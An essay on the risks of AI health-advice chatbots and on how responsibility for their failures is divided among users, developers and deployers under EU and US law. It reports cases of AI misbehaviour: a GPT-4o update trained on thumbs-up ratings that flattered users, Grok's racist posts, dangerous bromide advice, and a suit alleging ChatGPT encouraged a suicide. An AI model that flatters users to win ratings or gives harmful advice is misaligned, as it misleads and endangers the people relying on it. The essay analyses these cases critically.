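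Pew asked only chatbot users how helpful the information was, and people who found chatbots useless have probably stopped using them. Those who still use them often never find out whether an answer was right. Most colds get better whatever the patient does, so someone who follows useless advice will usually recover and may credit the chatbot. People in the Oxford trial were pleased with GPT-4o even though it had not helped them choose what to do.

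Length may also raise ratings. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that AI answers tend to be longer than doctors' and that patients often appreciated the extra detail. That detail may well be useful, but patients who can't judge its accuracy will appreciate it even when it is wrong.

### When ratings become training

Ratings do more damage if a developer uses them to train a model. In the usual method, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people can't see that one answer contains a medical error, they will choose based on what they can see, such as tone, length or whether an answer agrees with them. Training then makes the assistant more pleasing but does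 little for its accuracy.

Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, while some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. As a quick fix, OpenAI also changed the system prompt, as Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) note in *Who Controls the Conversation?*

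The ratings that Afolabi and colleagues collected suggest that developers could choose very different models depending on what they ask people to rate. Laypeople found Gemini easiest to understand, so a developer going by that rating would have chosen the model that doctors rated least accurate. Asking which model gave the clearest steps to take would have led the developer to ChatGPT, which the doctors rated most accurate. Among ChatGPT's own answers, laypeople found the more accurate ones harder to understand (a correlation of −0.37), so training for ease of understanding alone could make answers worse.

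An accurate answer still has to be easy to understand to be useful. It makes sense for laypeople to rate what they can judge, such as whether they understood the answer and know what to do next, and for clinicians to rate accuracy and omissions. None of these researchers trained a model on lay ratings of health answers, so we don't know how much such training would reduce accuracy.

### What one user can't see

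Users normally can't see the system prompt either, though it can change the advice they get. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about these hidden instructions. 43% knew they existed, 45% had suspected it, and only 12% had no idea. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI fairly high (62 out of 100 on average), so the wider public is probably less aware.

Most of them (89%) wanted some transparency about system prompts, but only 27% wanted to see the full text, and 23% preferred a summary. Similarly, 79% wanted some control, but only 8% wanted to edit the instructions freely. Nearly three quarters (73%) considered the security risks of publishing system prompts a valid concern.

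Publishing a system prompt mainly helps people who have the time and skill to study it. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist posts, and the company blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Because xAI publishes instructions for Grok, outsiders could follow the edits over the next week, including the removal of a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims. A patient who read a similar file for a health assistant would learn much less, because the wording doesn't show how often an instruction leads to bad advice. Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic tests of this.

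Users also can't see how often an assistant fails. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations with native speakers of English and 4% of conversations with everyone else. A person in the second group who has 20 conversations has a 44% chance of getting no dangerous advice (0.96²⁰), and may not recognise dangerous advice if they get it. Detecting the difference between the groups reliably would take about 1,100 conversations from each and an expert to check them.

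Developers have that many conversations. A deployer may have fewer, but it knows its users and the local rules, so Marta's tenants' charity could have a housing adviser check a random sample of answers every month. An outside auditor can send the same question under different names without needing private data. A regulator can compare companies if they have to supply the figures.

### Testing, monitoring and reporting

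Problems are easiest to find before release, by watching people of different ages, education levels and first languages use the assistant. Google's team had to test its prototype with real people to discover that users overlooked the prototype's questions, because simulated users read everything.

Reporting results by group matters as much as recruiting varied people. In Li's trial of video lessons, rural residents gained less, which the average benefit alone would not have shown.

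Testing can't anticipate everything people will ask, so developers also have to monitor real conversations. This requires knowing which group a user belongs to and whether the answer was right, and both are hard to determine. Anthropic could compare long-term users with everyone else because accounts show when people signed up, but accounts don't show how much schooling people had. To measure success, the company also relied on Claude's own ratings.

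A better way to learn whether answers were right is to ask users later what a health professional diagnosed, as *SymptomAI* did. A developer could also recruit a panel of volunteers who state their education and first language, and have clinicians check a sample of their chats. Not everyone would volunteer. Only 29% of the chatbot users in Pew's June survey were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable.

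Without such a panel, the average mostly reflects the people who use assistants most. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of US college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with no more than a high school education. A serious problem in the second group could therefore barely change a company's overall figures. No developer appears to have published error rates for real health conversations broken down by users' education or first language.

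*Incident reporting* means collecting cases in which something went wrong, which can reveal dangers nobody thought to test for. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism, or bromide poisoning, after following advice on eating less salt. One such case is enough to justify a new test or warning. It can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many people received similar advice or how many fell ill without connecting it to a chat.

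A "report a problem" button in the chat would miss many of these cases, because people won't report advice they don't realise was wrong. Doctors and pharmacists are more likely to recognise the mistake, but they can only report it if they know the patient asked a chatbot. They could routinely ask patients about chatbot use, as they already ask about herbal remedies and other medicines. The problems with GPT-4o and Grok came to light within days because anybody can recognise flattery or racism, but an answer that leaves out a warning about ibuprofen looks normal.

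## Who should carry the burden, and where does the law put it?

The man with the sore knee couldn't tell that the answer he received lacked a warning about ibuprofen. He didn't mention his ramipril, and the assistant didn't ask what other medicines he took. People can agree about what went wrong and still disagree about who should have prevented it.

Responsibility here mainly means the duty to prevent a failure. Who pays after a failure is a separate question, though the threat of having to pay is one of the main ways to make a company take that duty seriously.

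### Reasons for giving someone the duty

It makes no sense to give a duty to somebody who can't carry it out. We should judge ability by what a person actually knows, and the man had no reason to think of mentioning his ramipril. Developers also have limits, because they can train a model to ask about other medicines but can't make anyone answer.

Knowing about a danger usually adds to a party's duty. Since the Oxford trial came out in February 2026, developers can't plausibly claim not to know that people leave out symptoms. Companies often respond by warning users under the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes, but this doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

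Economists prefer to assign the burden on grounds of cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff put the test differently, asking which party is best placed to compare the two costs and act on the result. The second version favours putting the burden on developers, because users can't weigh a risk when nobody has told them how large it is. Neither version measures fairness. For example, a poor tenant might be the cheapest avoider of a loss that a rich company caused.

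A company's profit from an AI system is a better reason to make it pay for harm than to make it responsible for preventing harm. The company can spread the cost of compensation over all its customers, while an injured person would otherwise bear the loss alone. But the party that profits isn't always the one that can prevent the harm. Marta's charity earns nothing from its assistant, yet it could have put the region in the system prompt. Users benefit too, especially if they get free advice at any hour.

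When good answers depend on the user's skill, people with less schooling or weaker English are likely to do worse. However, very strict duties on companies could hurt the same people. A company that fears lawsuits may train its assistant to refuse health questions, which matters most to people without a good doctor. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports on a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that interprets patients' growing reliance on chatbots as a sign that people can't get care.

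Finally, people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. An assistant shouldn't hide a treatment because its developer thinks patients will choose unwisely, or demand a full medical history before it discusses cough syrup. This entitlement supports leaving users to look after themselves, as some people propose, only when the outcome reflects a choice. A man who declines a PSA test after hearing about its harms has made a choice, but a man who damages his kidneys because nobody mentioned an interaction has not. Respect for the second man's judgement is a reason to give him the information, and therefore a reason to design the assistant better.

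### An invented cost comparison

Calabresi's test needs numbers, and I know of none for prompting lessons or redesigned assistants, so these are invented.

Suppose an assistant has a million users. Teaching each of them for 30 minutes would take 500,000 hours. The developer could instead spend 20,000 hours training the assistant to ask for missing facts, which would add 5 seconds to every conversation. If each user has 100 conversations, the added time is about 139,000 hours, and the total is 159,000. If each user has 400 conversations, the total is 576,000 hours, so teaching users would take less time. The two approaches take the same time at about 346 conversations per user.

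| Conversations per user | Teaching | Assistant asks every time | Assistant asks in one conversation in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500,000 hours | 159,000 hours | 34,000 hours |
| 400 | 500,000 hours | 576,000 hours | 76,000 hours |

The engineering time hardly affects the result. Spread over 100 million users, it comes to less than a second each, and the break-even point only moves to about 360 conversations. The delay matters much more, so a developer can avoid most of the lost time by having the system ask only when the answer depends on a missing fact.

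Equal hours also don't mean equal results. At 400 conversations per user, teaching prevents more failures per hour than asking every time only if it prevents at least 87% as many failures in total. At 100 conversations, it would have to prevent more than three times as many as asking does. Lessons have improved people's prompts modestly, and most of the trials measured this within minutes of the lesson. But a lesson may also help people use other assistants, while each developer has to pay for its own redesign.

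The comparison also shows why companies may not choose the remedy that takes less total time. In the case with 100 conversations, users supply 139,000 of the 159,000 hours even when the developer does the redesign. A developer that counts only its own time will compare its 20,000 hours of redesign work with none, and prefer that users learn. Making it pay for some of the failures would change that calculation, which is what Calabresi had in mind.

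### The case for skilled users

In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026), Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, describes workshops held in October 2026. A recurring theme was that people now use chatbots to ask about symptoms, prepare for appointments, write complaints and criticise their treatment plans.

He concedes that the NHS has no obvious mandate to teach people how to use commercial products, but he argues that people will use them anyway, so it is worth asking whether the NHS should help them do it more safely. A health service can teach its patients without waiting for an American company to redesign ChatGPT.

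Flashman also worries about privacy, which better-designed questions could make worse. He recalls Care.data, an English programme to join up patients' records. Up to 1.5 million people had registered to opt out by May 2016, and the NHS closed the programme that July. He suspects many of the same patients now paste test results and lists of medicines into chatbots without asking where the information goes. A lesson could teach them what not to share more reliably than an assistant whose developer wants the data.

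Some American patient advocates regard prompting skill as the bare minimum and want patients to learn what they call critical AI health literacy, which means asking whose interests a system serves, checking its answers against other sources, and using AI to challenge hospitals and insurers. One of them had restless legs syndrome, and her medicine was making it worse. She found newer guidelines that no longer recommended the drug as a first choice, had GPT-4o summarise them on one page, and sent the page to her doctor, who agreed to change the treatment. Another used several AI assistants to appeal against a health system's refusal to replace his heart device with the same brand.

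This argument's greatest strength is that it doesn't assume the company is on the patient's side. If an insurer provides an assistant that never mentions appeals, nobody can expect the insurer to fix it, and a patient who knows to ask elsewhere is better off. No design standard will anticipate every conflict of interest, and people who rely entirely on a system to ask the right questions also rely on whoever chose those questions.

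But both patients were unusually capable. The first already knew how to find clinical guidelines and studies, and the second could compare medical devices. Their cases show what a skilled person can do with an assistant, but are little evidence of how many people could learn to do the same. The advocates accept that individual empowerment can't fix structural inequities. Flashman's proposal is more modest and easier to defend, but "they will use it anyway" is equally a reason to make the product safer.

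### The case for safer systems

Engineers who design machines first try to remove a hazard, then guard against what remains, and only then warn people about any danger that is left. A paper shredder, for example, can have a slot too narrow for a finger. If the slot has to be wider, a switch can stop the blades when somebody lifts the cover. A warning sticker comes last because it works only if people see it, understand it and remember it every time they use the shredder.

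The same order would apply to the man with the sore knee. A developer could remove much of the hazard by having the assistant ask about other medicines before it suggests a painkiller. It could also add a guard that would help even if the man ignored the question, such as a separate check that finds any reply recommending ibuprofen and adds who shouldn't take it. The notice "Check important information" is equivalent to the warning sticker, near the bottom of the list. Prompting lessons belong there too, since they also depend on people remembering.

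This is a good argument against relying on warnings, but the comparison with machines has limits. A shredder does one thing, whereas people ask an assistant about almost anything, and removing every hazard would leave it with nothing useful to tell them. If every mention of ibuprofen came with six warnings, people would soon skip them. Developers also can't fully test a guard, because users will ask questions nobody anticipated.

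The psychologist James Reason reached a similar conclusion from studying accidents in hospitals, aircraft and power stations. In *Human error* (*BMJ*, 2000), he contrasted two approaches. The person approach is to attribute an error to somebody's forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, and respond with reminders, retraining or blame. The system approach is to expect people to make mistakes, and change their working conditions so that mistakes are less likely or do less damage.

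Reason observed that errors tend to recur in the same circumstances, whoever is involved. If one chatbot user in a hundred left out a decisive symptom, we might reasonably look for the cause in that user. But in the Oxford transcripts, 16 of 30 opening messages were incomplete, which suggests a problem with asking people to describe an illness in an empty text box.

Reason was writing about trained staff whose managers control their equipment and shifts. A developer has less control over a patient at home, but it controls the chat. Members of the public have also had no training, so the system approach arguably suits them even better. It doesn't excuse everything a user does, though. If an assistant clearly tells someone to call an ambulance, and they understand, can call and decide not to, a better product would probably not have helped.

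### Who should supply what?

The most convincing objection to leaving everything to design is that an assistant needs some information that only the user has. No developer can know whether a man takes ramipril, or whether he would rather live with a slow-growing cancer than risk the side effects of treatment.

But people can have a fact without knowing that it matters. Only taxpayers know what they earned, yet tax offices still send them a form listing what to report. It seems fair to expect taxpayers to fill in the form honestly, but not to write it themselves.

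| What a good answer needs | Who has it | What developers or deployers should do | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other medicines | User | Have the assistant ask when the advice depends on them | Answer truthfully, or say "I don't know" |
| Which outcomes matter most | User | Have the assistant set out the options and ask | Decide |
| Local rules and deadlines | Deployer | Put them in the system and keep them current | Name the town, if asked |
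| Error rates for different groups | Developer, if it measures them | Measure them and fix the gaps | Nothing |

Users still have some responsibility under this division. Someone who gives false answers, or withholds a fact after the assistant has explained why it needs it, is more responsible for what follows. Teaching people is also still useful, because they have to notice that they have a problem.

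### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to promote "AI literacy", but this duty doesn't help people like Marta. The original version required companies to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on a company's behalf. Companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

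The change took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) describes the amended duty as an obligation of means, so a company has to make an effort but not achieve a particular result. Lawmakers explained that strict requirements didn't suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones.

If Marta's charity were in the EU, it would therefore have to support its housing advisers, but not its clients, in learning about the assistant. Marta has no duties under the Act either. Eduverse's copy of the current text, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines "deployer" to exclude people who use AI for a personal, non-professional purpose. The definition of AI literacy mentions the people an AI system affects, but nobody has a duty to teach them. The law firm Ropes & Gray, commenting on the Commission's 2025 guidance, couldn't see why or how an organisation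 would be responsible for its clients' AI literacy.

In the same guidance, the European Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". The warning applies at least as well to members of the public who get one line of small print.

The Act's rules on instructions and human oversight are more demanding, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. The rule on instructions, which the European Commission reproduces online as *Article 13*, requires providers to tell deployers how accurate their system is, which foreseeable misuses could be dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. This is close to what a patient with limited English would need somebody to check, but the information goes to the deployer, not the patient.

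The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, interpret their output and override it. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough and whether the Act should regulate the bias itself, since a system's design and the setting where people use it can also cause the bias. In *IAPP's EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter warns that people treat oversight as a "panacea" although humans don't always judge an AI system's decisions well. In Reason's terms, the Act mostly takes a system approach, but its awareness rule takes a person approach.

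These rules don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most general assistants will probably stay outside them even then. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Software for sorting emergency patients is on the high-risk list, but a general chatbot that millions of people ask about chest pain isn't, unless its provider presents it as a tool for sorting patients. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse, but such misuse doesn't make a system high-risk. A company can therefore reduce its duties by declaring that its product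 isn't for medical use, even if people use it for that.

One duty does apply to ordinary chatbots. The European Commission explains that providers must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. That rule has applied since August 2026. It may make some users more careful, but Marta wouldn't have learned from it that she needed to name her town.

The amendment also allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in any AI system, if this is strictly necessary and they protect the data. It explicitly makes this processing optional.

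### Who pays when someone gets hurt?

The EU's new product liability rules matter more for injured users. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and AI providers as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The rules also cover free products that a company supplies in the course of business.

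Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Products on the market before that date remain under the 1985 rules, according to The Art of Service's *EU Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853)*. Assistants change so often that courts will have to decide when an updated one counts as a new product.

The bromide poisoning case mentioned earlier shows how a claim might work. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it, and ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and stayed for three weeks. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the upper limit of the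 normal range is 7.3. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, its answer mentioned bromide but included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

Suppose this happened in the EU in 2027 with a new assistant. The man suffered a physical injury, so the directive covers this kind of harm. He would then have to show that the assistant was defective, which the European Parliament summarises as lacking the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also consider foreseeable uses. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the company couldn't win just by pointing to the warning under the chat window.

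A patient would find it very hard to prove how a model came to give an answer. Product Law Perspective (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that courts must presume a defect if, for example, the company ignores an order to disclose evidence. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company could argue that the man was partly to blame because he had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself, and a court could reduce his compensation.

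A less obvious defence could defeat the claim entirely. The developer might argue that the chatbot's answer is just information, which the directive says is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice heard a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The man's best reply would be that his complaint is about the software, which should have asked why he wanted to replace chloride or checked its answer for poisons. It is unclear which argument would win, and the directive's value to people who get bad advice depends heavily on the outcome.

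Marta would get nothing under the directive, because it doesn't cover people who only lose money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that handle people's finances: a company that sells one under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it wasn't at fault, but this no-fault liability doesn't cover lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses from its agent.

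The EU planned a separate law on AI liability, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about bringing the proposal back. For now, someone in Marta's position has to rely on national law.

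A Canadian case suggests that this can work. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline, which was the deployer, argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't, and it did not expect him to check the chatbot's answer.

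### Terms of use and American courts

The companies' own contracts put much more of the burden on users. In its standard terms in late 2025, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice, and to evaluate its answers before using them. Anthropic went further in its consumer terms and told them not to rely on any of Claude's answers without independently confirming their accuracy. Both companies limited what they would normally pay to $100 or what the user had paid over a set period, whichever was more. The period was the previous 12 months for OpenAI and the previous six for Anthropic.

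If users followed Anthropic's rule literally, Claude would be pointless for most questions, because they could have started with the source they used to confirm its answer. OpenAI's rule is more realistic, but it still leaves users to notice omissions. Such terms are better understood as attempts to assign liability than as advice on how to use the product, and they don't always succeed. Under the new EU directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

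Anthropic's 2025 usage policy placed a separate burden on deployers. Organisations that used Claude to give the public legal or medical advice had to have a qualified professional review it first. If the charity built its assistant on Claude, a housing lawyer might have had to read the reply before Marta did. That review would have prevented her loss, but few charities could afford it for every chat.

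American courts have started to consider whether a chatbot can be a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A European court would have to draw much the same distinction between software and information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

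*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how a company can use its terms of use as a defence. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, noting that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from getting round its safeguards. Whatever its merits, this defence treats a 16-year-old in distress as having agreed to a division of responsibility.

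Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a company sued for harm involving AI that it developed, modified or used can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame somebody else, including the user. The law removes one excuse that could leave nobody responsible, but it doesn't set out how to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved.

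### Is asking a chatbot about health "misuse"?

ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, named the misuse of AI chatbots the top health technology hazard of 2026. According to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026), ECRI's concerns include that chatbots can give false or biased information in answers that sound expert, and that developers haven't validated the general versions of these tools for healthcare.

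The warning is reasonable, but "misuse" is an odd word for it. We normally say that someone misuses a product when they use it in a way they should know not to, such as drying a cat in a microwave. When a sensible question gets wrong information in reply, the fault is in the answer. If asking an unvalidated tool about health counts as misuse, then nearly everyone who does it is at fault, however carefully they ask. According to TechTarget, about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask it about health.

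Companies also encourage this use. OpenAI's October 2025 policies barred people from using its services for tailored medical advice that requires a licence, unless a professional was involved. Yet its ChatGPT Health tool lets people connect their medical records and get personalised answers. OpenAI says the tool isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment, but a patient with a worrying test result may struggle to tell a personalised explanation from medical advice.

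The AI Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is more useful, because it covers uses that a product's maker didn't intend but could reasonably expect, and makes them the maker's concern. A developer that knows people will ask about chest pain has to plan for those questions, even if its terms forbid them.

ECRI may not have meant to blame patients. Its president called for "disciplined oversight" and detailed guidelines, which are tasks for institutions. In its announcement, ECRI advised users to learn the tools' limits and verify what they read, and health systems to train clinicians, set up committees and audit the tools they use. This is sound advice for people who can't change the product, and hospitals are ECRI's usual audience. But it leaves the product as it is, so a reader could easily conclude that the hazard comes from how people ask.

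The American Medical Association avoids this by giving patients ready-made prompts while also asking federal lawmakers for stronger safeguards. A health organisation can teach people to manage with today's assistants without blaming users for the assistants' failures.
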